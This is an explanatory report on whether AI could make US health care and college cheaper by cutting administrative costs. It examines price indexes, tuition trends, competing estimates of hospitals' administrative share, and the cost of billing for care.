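# Could AI Make Health Care and Education Cheaper by Cutting Administrative Costs?

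## What would it mean for health care or education to become cheaper?

Health care and college are two of the most expensive things American households buy, and US hospitals and universities spend a large part of their money on work other than treatment and teaching. How large a part depends on what one counts. Hospitals employ people to check patients' insurance, turn medical records into billing codes and chase unpaid claims. Universities employ admissions officers, accountants and many other people who don't teach. Most of this work involves documents, and large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can now read, fill in and draft documents well. Some economists and technologists therefore expect AI to make health care and college cheaper.

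"Cheaper" can mean several things. A hospital that halves its billing staff costs less to run, but that doesn't necessarily lower anyone's bill.

### Cost, price, spending and the bill

The College Board, the non-profit behind the SAT, publishes a yearly survey of tuition. The latest edition, *Trends in College Pricing and Student Aid 2026* (Ma, Warner and Edwards, 2026), defines costs as what a college spends on delivering instruction, including buildings and salaries, and prices as what students and parents face. The published price is the sticker price, and the net price is what the family still has to cover after grants.

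The split is more complicated in health care, where a hospital has a list price, a different price agreed with each insurer, and a share of the agreed price that the patient pays. Total spending is the price multiplied by the number of visits, scans or operations.

These quantities can move in opposite directions. Suppose a clinic sees 1,000 patients a year. Each visit costs the clinic $100, of which $20 is paperwork. The agreed price is $120; the patient pays $30 and the insurer pays the rest. The clinic then buys AI software that halves the paperwork, and its doctors use the time this saves to see 200 more patients.

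| | Before | After, price unchanged | After, price cut by the whole saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visits | 1,000 | 1,200 | 1,200 |
| Cost per visit | $100 | $90 | $90 |
| Price per visit | $120 | $120 | $110 |
| Total spending | $120,000 | $144,000 | $132,000 |
| Clinic's surplus | $20,000 | $36,000 | $24,000 |
| Patient pays per visit | $30 | $30 | $30 |

When the clinic's cost per visit falls by 10%, total spending still rises, by 20% if the clinic keeps its price the same and by 10% if it passes on the whole saving. The patient pays a flat $30 either way, so any price cut goes to the insurer. The higher spending is hardly a failure, since 200 more people see a doctor, but it makes total spending a poor test of whether AI has saved anything.

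Current figures show the same pattern. According to Altarum's *July 2026 Health Sector Economic Indicators Briefs* (2026), health care prices rose 2.8% in the year to May 2026, while spending on personal health care rose 5.8%. Prices account for about half of the increase in spending, and the rest comes from more care or more elaborate care.

The cost and price of hip and knee replacements have both fallen. Surgeons used to open the joint with a cut of 10 to 12 inches, and in the early 2000s the average patient spent five days in hospital. Smaller incisions and better anesthesia let many more people go straight home, and by 2024 surgeons did over three-quarters of these operations on an outpatient basis. *Has the United States Bent the Health Care Cost Curve?* (Cutler and Klarnet, 2026), a Brookings Institution paper by two Harvard economists, puts the payment for an outpatient procedure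 about 40% below the payment for an inpatient one. Providers' own costs fell enough that their profit margin on the operation still rose, so payers and providers shared the saving.

Prices can also fall when costs do not. Since 2013, a rule in Medicare, the federal insurance program mainly for people over 65, has discouraged hospitals from admitting patients they expect to keep for less than two days. Hospitals instead hold these patients "under observation" and bill at outpatient rates, which cuts the payment by roughly two-thirds. Cutler and Klarnet classify this as purely a price cut because it involved no new technology.

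### Slower rises, relative falls and deflation

"Cheaper" can mean a lower price in dollars or a lower price relative to other things. In the year to May 2026, medical care prices rose 2.6% and consumer prices as a whole rose 4.2%, according to the government's inflation release, *Consumer Price Index CPI May 2026* (2026). A $1,000 medical bill that rose at the average rate for medical care became $1,026. Had it risen as fast as consumer prices overall, it would have become $1,042. Medical care therefore became about 1.5% cheaper relative to consumer prices overall, even though the bill rose by $26. Price deflation means a fall in the dollar amount, which here would have required a bill under $1,000. A slowdown in medical price increases does not guarantee either kind of fall. If medical prices rise 3% after rising 5% the year before, and other prices rise 2%, medical care still becomes more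 expensive relative to other things.

A fall in relative price also depends on other prices. In the year to February 2026, medical care prices rose 3.4% and prices overall rose 2.4%, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. By May, medical inflation had fallen by 0.8 points and general inflation had risen by 1.8 points, mostly because of energy, so medical prices were rising more slowly than prices overall. About two-thirds of the apparent improvement in medicine's relative price therefore came from faster increases in other prices, such as gasoline.

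Tuition needs the same care. *Net College Tuition Prices Keep Falling* (Palmer, 2026) reports the College Board's finding that public colleges are getting cheaper after adjustment for inflation. That is correct, but the bill can still be larger. Published tuition and fees for in-state students at public four-year colleges rose by $350 this year, to $12,290. That 2.9% increase was below general inflation, which CBS News (2026) put at 3.7% over the year to September.

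A fall in relative price still helps households. If wages keep up with general inflation, a service whose price rises more slowly takes a smaller share of each paycheck. But a promise that AI will make health care "deflationary" means that prices will fall in dollars, which is rare in medicine outside drugs. On a podcast that Brookings released with the cost-curve paper, Cutler recalled, for example, that the first drugs to cure hepatitis C cost $85,000 a treatment and that the price fell to $25,000 within two or three years. Rival drugs had arrived, and insurers made the manufacturers compete on price.

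### The price record

For decades, the prices of medical care and college rose much faster than other prices. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Consumer Price Index* (2026) release for October shows medical care services costing 6.57 times their 1982–84 average, compared with 3.38 times for consumer prices overall. Hospital prices have risen the most, more than quadrupling since December 1996. According to KFF's *How Does Medical Inflation Compare to Inflation*, medical prices have grown 33% more than consumer prices overall since January 2000.

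Tuition rose in a similar way. After inflation, the published price of a year at a public four-year college nearly doubled, from $6,320 in 1996–97 to $12,290 in 2026–27. Over the same period, it rose by about two-thirds at private non-profit colleges, to $46,350, and by about a third at public two-year colleges, to $4,210.

Both increases have since slowed. Over the last ten years, published tuition, adjusted for inflation, fell 8% at public four-year colleges and 12% at public two-year colleges, and stayed flat at private non-profit colleges. Tuition in dollars still rose at all three, because consumer prices rose by much more than 12%.

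Net tuition has dropped much further, falling 48% after inflation at public colleges since 2012, according to *Why Colleges Can't Just Cut Costs*, a personal-finance article (Farrington, 2026). The two periods do not match exactly, but the gap between this and the 8% fall in the sticker price suggests that grants are the main cause. When someone else pays through grants, students' tuition can halve without the college saving anything on administration. *The surprising truth about those soaring college tuition prices* (Barnum, 2026) adds that most students attend public institutions and many pay far less than the listed price, so few pay the elite-college prices that fill the news.

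Cutler and Klarnet give the most thorough account of the slowdown in health spending growth. Health spending rose from about 5% of GDP in 1960 to 17.2% in 2010, according to Conversable Economist's *bending the curve of health care costs at last* (2026). Extending the official 2010 forecast to 2024 gives 21.2% of GDP, or $6.3 trillion. The actual figure was 18.0%, nearly $1 trillion less. Cutler and Klarnet found no other 14-year period since 1960 in which health spending grew so slowly relative to the economy.

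Cutler and Klarnet attribute about 24% of the gap to slower price growth, which fell from one or two percentage points a year above general inflation to roughly level with it. Another 21% comes from technology that saves money, such as the outpatient surgery above and drugs that prevent heart attacks. Patients' higher share of the bill, insurers' restrictions and new ways of paying doctors explain between a tenth and a quarter. Improved health and older products getting cheaper (when drugs go off patent, for instance) add a little over a tenth, and a sixth to a third remains unexplained. Less paperwork is not among the listed explanations, and insurers' administrative spending falls in a residual category that Cutler and Klarnet did not analyze in detail.

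Spending less than forecast is a lenient standard for "cheaper," because health care spending still rose faster than the economy. Starting in 2010 also makes the later growth look smaller, because 2010 was a recession year in which health care's share of GDP was unusually high. The paper reports, however, that its conclusions do not depend on the choice of year. Spending growth picked up again in 2023 and 2024 and continued into 2025, and Altarum puts the share at 18.4% in May 2026. The prices that private insurers pay hospitals also kept rising faster than general inflation, though the gap narrowed from 2.3 points a year in 2000–10 to 0.5 points in 2011–24.

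The choice of price index also matters. *Service costs aren't exploding anymore*, an essay by the economics blogger Noah Smith on Noahpinion, compares the Consumer Price Index (CPI) with the price index for personal consumption expenditures (PCE). By the CPI, medical prices kept rising faster than other prices through the 2010s. By the PCE index, they rose about as fast as other prices from around 2009, and more slowly after the pandemic. The PCE index gives health care more weight because it includes what governments and non-profits spend on people's behalf, and it is designed to adjust more fully for improvements in quality. Smith also divides median income by health care prices and finds that care has become more affordable since about 2012. But median income doesn't show how unevenly incomes grow. Cutler pointed out on the podcast that health costs go up for everyone, while much of the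 growth in income goes to only some people.

### Baumol's cost disease

One standard explanation of the long rise in costs, known as Baumol's cost disease, does not depend on waste. William Baumol and William Bowen set it out in the 1960s while writing about the finances of the performing arts.

Suppose a factory worker and a teacher each earn $20 an hour. The worker makes ten toys in that hour, so the labor in a toy costs $2. The teacher gives one lesson, which costs $20, or as much as ten toys. Over the years, better machines double the worker's output to twenty toys an hour, and the worker's pay doubles to $40. The labor in a toy still costs $2. The school has to pay $40 as well, or its teachers will leave for the factory. The lesson hasn't changed, but it now costs $40, or as much as twenty toys.

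If each one-hour lesson also requires half an hour of forms, it costs $60 at a wage of $40 an hour. Software that does the forms cuts the cost by a third, to $40. That reduction happens only once, so the lesson will cost $80 when wages next double.

How much of the historical rise comes from this mechanism and how much from growing administration is disputed. The theory also fits the last fifteen years less well than the fifty before. Smith observes that American manufacturing productivity went flat around the time of the 2008 recession while productivity in the whole economy kept growing, which means that productivity growth in services must have sped up. Cutler and Klarnet argue that if rising wages and stagnant productivity were the whole explanation, health care's share of the economy should have kept climbing after 2010. Same-day discharge after a knee replacement also suggests that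 health care can become more productive.

### Who pays whom

Most working-age Americans get health insurance through an employer, which pays part of the premium and deducts the rest from wages. The insurer then bargains with hospitals and doctors over prices. KFF's *Hospital Prices Have Risen Much Faster for Private Insurance Than Medicare* explains that these prices depend partly on what care costs and partly on each side's bargaining power. Medicare sets its hospital prices by rule instead of bargaining, and Medicaid, the joint federal and state program for people on low incomes, generally does the same. Cutler and Klarnet cite estimates that private insurers pay 50% to 100% more per case than either program. Nearly half of Medicare's members have chosen private plans, known as Medicare Advantage, but those plans tend to copy Medicare's prices.

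When the clinic that saved $10 a visit treats a Medicare patient, the price stays the same and the clinic keeps the $10 until Medicare changes its rates. Since about 2012, Medicare has held many of its yearly increases roughly half a percentage point below the growth in providers' costs, whether or not a particular hospital has saved anything. It assumes that providers' productivity grows as fast as that of the whole economy. If the patient has private insurance, the clinic and the insurer can bargain over the $10 when they next negotiate their contract. Any share the insurer wins reaches workers' paychecks only if the insurer charges lower premiums and employers pass on the savings.

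Patients with high deductibles are an exception. They pay for most care themselves until their spending reaches a threshold, often $2,500 or more, so they save immediately when negotiated prices fall. The share of privately insured people in plans with high cost sharing rose from 13% in 2010 to 33% in 2025.

Savings at a college may not reach students either, though fewer parties share the cost than in health care. Students pay the net price. State governments, donors and the federal government pay much of the rest, partly through grants to particular students and partly through what the College Board calls general subsidies, which let a college charge everyone less than instruction costs. If a public university cuts its costs by $1,000 a student, it can lower tuition by $1,000 or spend the money on something else, or the legislature may cut its appropriation by the same amount. Students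 would see only the tuition cut, and tuition is less than half of what they need to cover. The College Board puts the full yearly budget for an in-state student at a public four-year college at $32,030, including housing, food, books and transport. Halving the published tuition would reduce that by about a fifth.

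## How much of health spending, and of a hospital's budget, is administrative?

Estimates of the administrative share of US hospital spending run from under 4% to over 66%, and both extremes come from the yearly cost reports that every hospital treating Medicare patients files. In these reports, hospitals sort their spending into cost centers, including one for administrative and general costs. In *Trends in hospital administrative costs* (2025), Handlon, Simpson and colleagues counted only the salaries in that cost center, which came to 3.6% of expenses at the average urban hospital in 2022. In *Hospital Administrative Expenditures Exceed Direct Patient Care by Nearly 2x* (2025), Trilliant Health, which advises hospitals, insurers and drug companies, counted everything except the pay of staff who care for patients directly, and arrived at 66.5% for 2023.

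Other researchers use definitions that fall in between. Dey (2026), in *Who measures the measurers*, counted the whole A&G cost center and found a median of 17.9% at non-profit hospitals. Himmelstein, Campbell and Woolhandler (2020), in *Health Care Administrative Costs in the United States and Canada, 2017*, added part of what hospitals spend on buildings, employee benefits and computers, and found a hospital average of 26.6%. Their better-known figure of 34.2% also covers insurers, doctors' offices and nursing homes. The economist Matthew Fiedler (2023) used a narrower national measure in *Testimony of Matthew Fiedler, Ph.D*, telling the Senate Budget Committee that dealings between providers and payers account for about 11% of health spending.

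| Study | What counts as administrative | Data | Year | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **National** | | | | |
| Himmelstein and colleagues | Insurers' overhead and profits, plus administration at hospitals, doctors' offices, nursing homes and home care agencies | Government accounts, Medicare cost reports, a 2011 survey of doctors | 2017 | 34.2% of spending in the sectors covered |
| Same dollars, larger denominator | As above | As above | 2017 | 23.3% of all health spending |
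| Fiedler | Dealings between providers and payers only | Provider surveys, insurers' filings | 2023 | About 11% of all health spending |
| **Hospitals** | | | | |
| Trilliant Health | Everything except direct-care pay | Medicare cost reports | 2023 | 66.5% |
| Himmelstein and colleagues | Administrative departments plus a portion of shared costs | Medicare cost reports | 2017 | 26.6% (average) |
| Handlon and colleagues | A&G cost center, urban hospitals | Medicare cost reports | 2022 | 21.0% (average) |
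| Dey | A&G cost center, non-profit hospitals | Medicare cost reports | 2023 | 17.9% (median) |
| Handlon and colleagues | Salaries within A&G, urban hospitals | Medicare cost reports | 2022 | 3.6% (average) |

### A third of health spending, or a quarter?

David Himmelstein, Terry Campbell and Steffie Woolhandler estimated that national spending on health care administration was $812 billion in 2017, or $2,497 per person. Insurers' overhead, including private insurers' profits and the government's cost of running its own programs, was $274.5 billion. Hospitals spent $303.5 billion on administration, doctors' offices $151.2 billion, nursing homes $44.4 billion, and home care agencies and hospices $38.5 billion.

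For hospitals, they sorted the cost centers into clinical, administrative and mixed, then divided the mixed costs in proportion to the other two. Suppose a hospital spends $60 million on care, $20 million on administration and $20 million on mixed items such as heating, employee benefits and computers. Administration is a quarter of the $80 million in clinical and administrative costs, so a quarter of the mixed costs, or $5 million, also counts as administrative. That raises the hospital's administrative share from 20% to 25%. This method probably explains a good part of the gap between their 26.6% and the shares of around 20% found by counting only the A&G cost center.

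The choice of denominator changes the national figure even more. The three researchers found no usable data on administration at dentists, pharmacies and several other providers, so they left those sectors, which made up 32% of US health spending, out of both the administrative total and the spending they divided it by. The administrative total of $812 billion was 34.2% of the remaining $2,375 billion, but 23.3% of all US health spending that year, which was about $3,492 billion.

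The true share of all spending must be higher than 23.3%, because dentists and pharmacists also have administrative costs. It would reach 34.2% only if the omitted sectors, which include retail drugs, research and construction, spent as large a share on administration as hospitals and insurers do. That seems unlikely. The paper's summary gives the share as a third of US health spending without this qualification. Penn LDI, a health economics institute at the University of Pennsylvania, puts the national share at 20% to 25%, and Handlon and colleagues cite a range of 15% to 30%. The $812 billion is 23.3% of all health spending, which falls within both ranges.

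Himmelstein and Woolhandler also have a stake in the debate, because they co-founded Physicians for a National Health Program, which campaigns for single-payer insurance. Both have also advised Senator Bernie Sanders without pay, as they disclose in the paper. Some of their choices raise the estimate, such as counting insurers' profits as administration. But they also left out some administrative spending, because they had no current data on what employers spend running health benefits and they counted any paperwork that hospitals record in clinical departments as clinical. They consider the figure for doctors' offices the least certain, because it rests on a 2011 survey of how much time practices spent dealing with insurers.

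### The comparison with Canada

By the same method, administration accounted for 17.0% of health spending in Canada, or $551 per person. Each province pays for hospital and doctors' care through one public plan, so doctors bill one insurer under one set of rules. Most hospitals receive a lump sum for the year and do little billing for individual patients. Administration made up 13.1% of Canadian hospitals' spending, about half the American share.

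Maryland caps each hospital's total revenue, as a Canadian budget does, but its hospitals still bill for every patient. They spend about as much on administration as hospitals in other states, according to unpublished figures from Himmelstein. This suggests that a revenue cap may not cut administrative costs much unless hospitals also stop billing for each patient. *Administration's Share of Personnel in Veterans Health Administration and Private Sector Care* similarly found that the federal system for veterans, which has simpler financing, needs proportionally fewer administrative staff than private care does.

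Himmelstein and colleagues concluded that the gap with Canada reflects the inefficiency of private insurance. In their data, the gap is smaller when measured in workers than in dollars. American providers spent about four times as much per person on administration as Canadian providers did. But according to census data, the United States had 129.7 administrative workers per 10,000 residents at hospitals, doctors' offices and other places that deliver care, 46% more than Canada's 88.9.

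One reason is that doctors and nurses also deal with insurers, and their hours count in the dollar figures but not among administrative staff. Higher American pay, outside contractors and software probably account for some of the rest. The staff count leaves out insurers' own employees, so it understates the total difference. Still, American providers could cut far fewer clerks by matching Canada than the dollar gap suggests.

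The American share also grew while hospitals and doctors moved almost all their billing onto computers. The same group estimates that administration took 22% of US health spending in 1983, 31% in 1999 and 34.2% in 2017. Computers may have slowed the increase, since the amount of administrative work was growing. During those years, private insurers took over much of the administration of Medicare and Medicaid. Their overhead in Medicare Advantage was 12.3% of spending in 2017, compared with 2.0% in traditional Medicare, which the government runs. Overhead for all insurers and government programs rose from 5.5% of national health spending in 1999 to 7.9% in 2017.

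Fiedler's 11% is lower mainly because he leaves out general management, such as payroll and executive offices, as well as insurers' marketing and profits. He includes what providers spend on negotiating contracts, checking coverage, obtaining approvals, submitting claims and reporting on quality, plus what payers spend on their side of the same work. Much of the new AI software handles these tasks. He cautions against treating the whole amount as waste. Any system needs some way to pay doctors, and audits can catch fraud.

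### Why do hospitals differ so much?

Dey, a researcher at the University of Wisconsin's medical school, analyzed 2,142 non-profit acute care hospitals for the 2023 fiscal year. At the median hospital, administrative and general (A&G) costs were 17.9% of total costs. The share was below 12.4% at a tenth of the hospitals and above 25.1% at another tenth. The median was 20.3% at for-profit hospitals and 15.4% at government ones.

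Dey argues that this spread points to weak oversight. Hospitals track nurses' overtime and doctors' billable work closely, but the administrators who design those measurements seldom measure their own work in similar ways. If the nature of hospital care determined administrative costs, she writes, "this variation would not exist." If she were right, the potential saving would be large. A hospital at the 90th percentile for administrative share would have to cut nearly 9% of its total costs, all from administration, to reach the median.

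Dey's data alone can't support that conclusion. The hospitals have the same type of ownership and all provide short-term acute care, but she did not adjust for size, location, teaching status or how sick the patients were. A&G's share of expenses differs by location. Handlon and colleagues found that it averaged 21.0% at urban hospitals and 17.6% at rural ones in 2022.

A hospital's mix of services can also change its administrative share, even if the quality of its management stays the same. A hospital with total costs of $100 million, including $18 million of A&G, would be almost exactly at Dey's median. If it opened a cancer clinic that spent $44 million a year, mostly on drugs, and its existing offices absorbed the extra paperwork, its administrative share would fall to 12.5%, close to that of the leanest tenth, with no change in administrative spending. Real clinics would need some extra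 administration, but expensive drugs and devices still lower the percentage.

Accounting also differs between hospitals. One of the five hospital executives whom Handlon and colleagues interviewed said many rural hospitals can't afford full-time financial specialists, so staff with several other jobs prepare the cost report and classify expenses inconsistently. A chain's central office may also do work that an independent hospital does itself. After adjusting for other differences, Handlon and colleagues found that chain hospitals spent about 8% less of their budgets on A&G salaries.

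Dey points out that the spread barely changed from 2021 to 2023, which makes random reporting errors an unlikely cause. But teaching status and unusual ways of classifying costs can also last for years, so stability fits her explanation no better than the others. She acknowledges that differences between ownership types may partly reflect patients and teaching, and that her data don't prove the mechanism. Some of the spread is probably waste, but measuring how much would require comparing hospitals with similar patients and accounting.

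### Salaries and the rest of A&G

Handlon and colleagues followed the A&G cost center over time, using reports from 4,684 hospitals in 2011 and 4,424 in 2022.

| Average hospital | Urban, 2011 | Urban, 2022 | Rural, 2011 | Rural, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A&G as share of all expenses | 20.0% | 21.0% | 16.9% | 17.6% |
| A&G salaries as share of all expenses | 4.4% | 3.6% | 5.4% | 4.7% |
| A&G spending | $48.0 million | $92.8 million | $6.9 million | $11.7 million |
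| Salaries within A&G | $10.4 million | $15.7 million | $2.0 million | $2.9 million |

Administration made up a slightly larger share of hospital budgets in 2022 than in 2011, but administrative salaries made up a smaller share. At the average urban hospital, salaries fell from 22% of administrative and general spending in 2011 to about 17% in 2022. Rural hospitals spend a larger share of their budgets on these salaries than urban hospitals do, probably because even a hospital with 43 beds needs someone to keep the accounts.

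The remaining 83% includes legal, accounting, compliance and computing costs. The cost report does not break these down in enough detail to show which grew. The executives blamed insurers that deny or delay claims, changing regulations, electronic health records and the systems hospitals buy to get paid. They also expected cybersecurity to cost more. Five interviews are weak evidence, but the executives' explanation fits the shift away from salaries.

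Spending on administrative and general (A&G) salaries seems to put a tight limit on what AI could save. If software did half the work of an urban hospital's A&G employees, and the hospital halved what it spends on their pay, it would save 1.8% of its expenses before paying for the software. The software would then be a non-salary A&G cost, which would offset part of the saving.

That limit is too low, though, because some of the non-salary spending also pays for people. A hospital that closes its billing office and hires a contractor spends less on salaries, but clerks still do the work. Trilliant's breakdown gives a rough idea of how large this effect is. Its category for management and administrative labor, which includes contractors, came to 7.8% of hospital spending in 2023, about twice the salary share that Handlon and colleagues found. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because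 Trilliant added up all hospitals' dollars, which gives large hospitals more weight, while Handlon and colleagues averaged across hospitals. Even so, AI could affect more of the A&G budget than payroll alone. It would affect legal fees, insurance-related software and computer security differently, and some of these costs might rise.

### How Trilliant reached two-thirds

Trilliant took hospital data that the National Academy for State Health Policy (NASHP) had drawn from Medicare cost reports and grouped it as follows.

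| Category | 2011 | 2023 | Share of 2023 total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct patient care labor | $197 billion | $346 billion | 33.5% |
| Management and administrative labor | $53 billion | $81 billion | 7.8% |
| Home office and affiliates | $19 billion | $60 billion | 5.8% |
| Overhead labor | $32 billion | $49 billion | 4.7% |
| Capital | $43 billion | $62 billion | 6.0% |
| Other operating costs | $219 billion | $435 billion | 42.1% |

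Trilliant counts every row except the first as administrative, but under the definitions that NASHP (2024) published with the data, those rows include many costs that have little to do with paperwork. Overhead labor includes housekeepers, cooks and social workers. "Other operating costs" include medical supplies, drugs, rent, maintenance and laundry, so Trilliant counts a cancer patient's chemotherapy drugs as administration. At critical access hospitals, which are small rural hospitals that Medicare pays under special rules, "other operating costs" also include all labor, even nurses' pay. These hospitals account for a modest part of national spending, so they don't explain much of the 66.5%.

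Excluding capital and other operating costs lowers Trilliant's administrative share from 66.5% to 18.4%, about the same as the A&G figures. Also excluding housekeepers and other overhead labor leaves 13.6%, which consists of management and administrative labor and the central offices of hospital chains.

Trilliant reports that administrative spending grew by 87.2% between 2011 and 2023, while spending on direct patient care grew by 75.4%. Other operating costs accounted for two-thirds of the administrative increase. Management and administrative labor grew by 51.6%, more slowly than direct care, and fell from 9.4% of the total to 7.8%. Home office spending tripled, which may partly reflect independent hospitals joining chains. Together, management and administrative labor and home office spending rose from 12.8% of the total to 13.6%, a much smaller change than the headline growth figure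 suggests.

Allison Oakes, the study's lead author, defended the cost reports as broad indicators for the whole sector. She told HFMA, the trade association for hospital finance staff, that the data show "a lot of bloat" (*Administrative costs outpace direct patient care at US hospitals*, 2025). Some hospitals spend much more than others, and some of the extra is surely waste, but a category that combines drugs, rent and laundry can't show where the waste is.

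Hospitals have published high administrative figures when they could blame insurers. The American Hospital Association (2024) cited data from Strata Decision Technology, a company that sells financial software to hospitals, putting administrative costs at more than 40% of hospital expenses. When arguing that hospitals are expensive to run, the American Hospital Association (2026) emphasized instead that about 60% goes to doctors, nurses and other staff. The 60% is consistent with Trilliant's 33.5% for direct care, since the four labor categories in the table add up to 52% and NASHP's measure leaves out doctors who bill separately.

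### What the cost reports can show

Hospitals dispute the cost reports, which Trilliant describes as the "one indisputable source of truth" on health spending. A year before Trilliant's study, the American Hospital Association commissioned consultants to review NASHP's data tool. Much of their review, *Assessing the Gaps* (2024), concerns a break-even price that Trilliant did not use, but several of its criticisms apply to any study of administrative shares.

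Medicare designed its hospital cost reports when it paid hospitals according to their costs. Since the 1980s it has paid most hospitals fixed amounts, and it now uses the reports mainly to help set those amounts. The reports contain little about privately insured patients, and traditional Medicare supplied less than a sixth of hospital revenue in 2022. They don't always match a hospital's audited accounts, and the public data are, on average, more than a year old. Hospitals also differ in how they divide general administrative costs among their services.

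The association has an interest in casting doubt on data that others use to argue for lower prices, but independent researchers have reached a similar view. In May 2026, Nikhil Sahni, Ezekiel Emanuel, David Cutler and colleagues published a study of reports from more than 5,600 hospitals for 2010 to 2024. According to Penn LDI's summary, they found that the data are not detailed, accurate or usable enough for comparing hospitals, making operating decisions or deciding which administrative costs to cut. Georgetown CHIR, a health insurance research center, notes that the other main public sources, tax filings and audited statements, also vary in scope and quality.

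National totals and trends are more reliable than comparisons of individual hospitals, as long as hospitals don't change their accounting much over time. Dey's median stayed between 17.8% and 18.2% for three years. But the reports don't count the paperwork that doctors and nurses do in clinical departments as administration. If an AI program wrote a doctor's notes and saved her an hour a day, the A&G share would not fall, and it might rise because the hospital could record the subscription as an administrative cost.

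### Payment rules that add administration

Medicare's payment rules create some of hospitals' administrative work. Since 2012, Medicare has raised or lowered many hospitals' payments based on measures such as how many patients return within a month or catch infections. Hospitals must collect and report data for these value-based payment programs, and many hire staff to improve their scores. Zhou, Buxbaum and Ryan (2026), in *Mandatory Value-Based Payment Programs and Hospital Administrative Costs*, used cost reports from 2006 to 2020 to estimate how much the programs add to administrative costs. They counted nursing administration and medical records along with A&G, and these together make up nearly a quarter of hospital spending.

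Researchers compared the change in administrative costs at 2,820 hospitals in CMS' mandatory value-based care programs with the change at hospitals outside the programs, giving more weight to outside hospitals whose costs had previously followed a similar path. Participation was associated with an extra $1.23 million in administrative costs per hospital per year when the comparison group was Maryland's 42 general hospitals, which Medicare pays under a separate system. The increase was $0.93 million compared with critical access hospitals and $0.65 million compared with long-term hospitals. None of these groups closely resembles an ordinary city hospital, and the estimates are imprecise, though all three are increases. The range for the $0.65 million estimate runs from $0.01 million to $1.29 million. According to Fierce Healthcare's *CMS' mandatory VBC programs brought substantial administrative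 costs for hospitals*, the increase in salary costs held up when measured in different ways. The estimated increase in non-salary costs was larger but not statistically significant.

Nationally, the extra cost of reporting and score-keeping comes to more than $3 billion a year, or about 1% of the $303.5 billion that Himmelstein and colleagues attributed to hospital administration in 2017. No single program accounts for the total. The extra cost also seems to depend on how common Medicare Advantage plans are. HFMA's *$3 billion annual hospital VBP cost* reports that the increase was $2.29 million where these plans were most common and $0.95 million where they were least common.

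The most expensive program to administer paid hospitals a target amount for a hip or knee replacement and the next 90 days of recovery. Zhou and colleagues put its administrative cost at $1.40 million a year for each of 357 hospitals, or about $500 million in total. Even their low estimate of $0.30 million per hospital would total more than $100 million a year. Medicare officials say the program, which ran from 2016 to 2024, saved over $100 million, not counting what hospitals spent to take part. Medicare has nonetheless decided to expand it nationwide in 2028.

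When hospitals left the joint-replacement program, their administrative costs fell by $850,000 a year, about 60% of the original increase. Hospitals can evidently cut much of this administrative work without new software when a payer stops requiring it.

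## What does it cost to bill for care and get paid?

American insurers pay for most hospital care one claim at a time. A claim is an itemized request for payment, and the work of preparing it, sending it and collecting the money is called the revenue cycle. *Administrative Costs Associated With Physician Billing and Insurance-Related Activities* (Tseng, Kaplan and colleagues, 2018) traced that work at one large health system in North Carolina. Billing cost about $20 for a primary care visit and $215 for an operation with a hospital stay.

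### One claim, from booking to payment

Suppose a woman with insurance through her employer is having a planned back operation. Before she arrives, a registration clerk checks whether her policy is active, whether it covers this hospital and how much of her deductible remains. According to the latest yearly index from CAQH (2025), an industry non-profit that tracks administrative transactions, 96% of these checks are fully electronic. But insurers can be slow to update their enrollment records, and a name or plan that doesn't match can lead the insurer to deny the claim later.

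Her surgeon's office then has to find out whether her insurer requires prior authorization, meaning approval before the operation. Insurers don't share a common list of procedures that need it. The Peterson Health Technology Institute's *Administrative AI* (2026) reports that more than 5,000 procedure codes need approval from at least one of four large insurers, and only 3% of those need it from all four. Insurers also define medical necessity differently. A nurse or clerk gathers the supporting records and sends them in, often through the insurer's website or by fax, since only 40% of requests are fully electronic. If the insurer contests the request, the surgeon may end up discussing it by phone with a doctor who works for the insurer.

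After an operation, the surgeon writes a note, partly for the next doctor and partly to convince the insurer that the diagnosis justified the treatment. Doctors surveyed by Tseng and colleagues reported spending 15 minutes per operation, worth $51, on billing work that added nothing to care.

Coders in the billing office translate the notes into standard codes. For a hospital stay, the codes place the patient in a diagnosis-related group, which largely determines the payment. A serious complication in the notes may move the stay into a group that pays more, so the wording matters a great deal to both the hospital and the insurer. The surgeon's services go on a separate bill with different codes. Outside primary care, coding accounted for most of the billing office's work after the visit.

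Sending claims is the most automated step, with 98% sent fully electronically. If the insurer wants supporting records, though, staff often have to upload, fax or mail them. Only 24% of these attachments are fully electronic, down from 32% a year earlier. In the meantime, a cyberattack disrupted Change Healthcare, a company that relays claims between providers and insurers.

The insurer checks each claim against the patient's benefits, its contract with the hospital and its own medical policies. It may refuse to pay because a document is missing or a reviewer thinks the care was unnecessary. Medicare Advantage plans deny about 17% of claims at first, according to research that the American Hospital Association cites. Hospital staff correct and resubmit the claim, or a nurse or doctor helps write an appeal. The plans eventually reverse 57% of the denials. The remaining denials cost providers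 about 7% of their Medicare Advantage revenue, so a hospital that stopped appealing would lose a good deal more.

Finally, the insurer pays its share and sends an explanation of the amount. Hospital staff match the payment to the claim, look for shortfalls and bill the patient for the rest, which some patients never pay.

### What one bill costs

Tseng and colleagues interviewed 27 administrators in 2016 and 2017 and mapped every step a bill goes through. They multiplied the minutes each step takes by the cost per minute of the person doing it, then added a share of overhead such as buildings and computers. They estimated doctors' time from a survey of 34 doctors. The health system had about 1,600 doctors, and its billing office employed more than 1,500 full-time staff.

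| | Time | Total billing cost | Doctors' time within that | Billing for doctors' services, as share of doctors' revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Primary care visit | 13 min | $20.49 | $6.36 | 14.5% |
| Emergency visit, patient sent home | 32 min | $61.54 | $10.97 | 25.2% |
| General hospital stay | 73 min | $124.26 | $13.29 | 8.0% |
| Outpatient surgery | 75 min | $170.40 | $51.20 | 13.4% |
| Inpatient surgery | 100 min | $215.10 | $51.20 | 3.1% |

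The last column, which leaves out the hospital's own bill, shows that billing costs depend little on how much doctors earn for the care. Billing for the doctors' part of an operation cost $142 whether or not the patient stayed overnight, but the doctors earned $1,056 for the outpatient operation and $4,570 for the inpatient one. Cheap, frequent care therefore has the highest billing costs relative to what doctors earn. At this system's usual pace, a primary care doctor would have about 4,860 visits a year, and billing for them would cost nearly $100,000.

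Poor management doesn't seem to be the cause of these costs. The system had centralized its billing more than 15 years earlier and adopted a modern electronic record system in 2014. Tseng and colleagues found no obvious duplication and no highly paid people doing simple tasks. Federal officials had promoted electronic records partly as a way to streamline billing, but billing still took 14.5% of primary care revenue, slightly above the 10% to 14% that researchers had found before such records became common.

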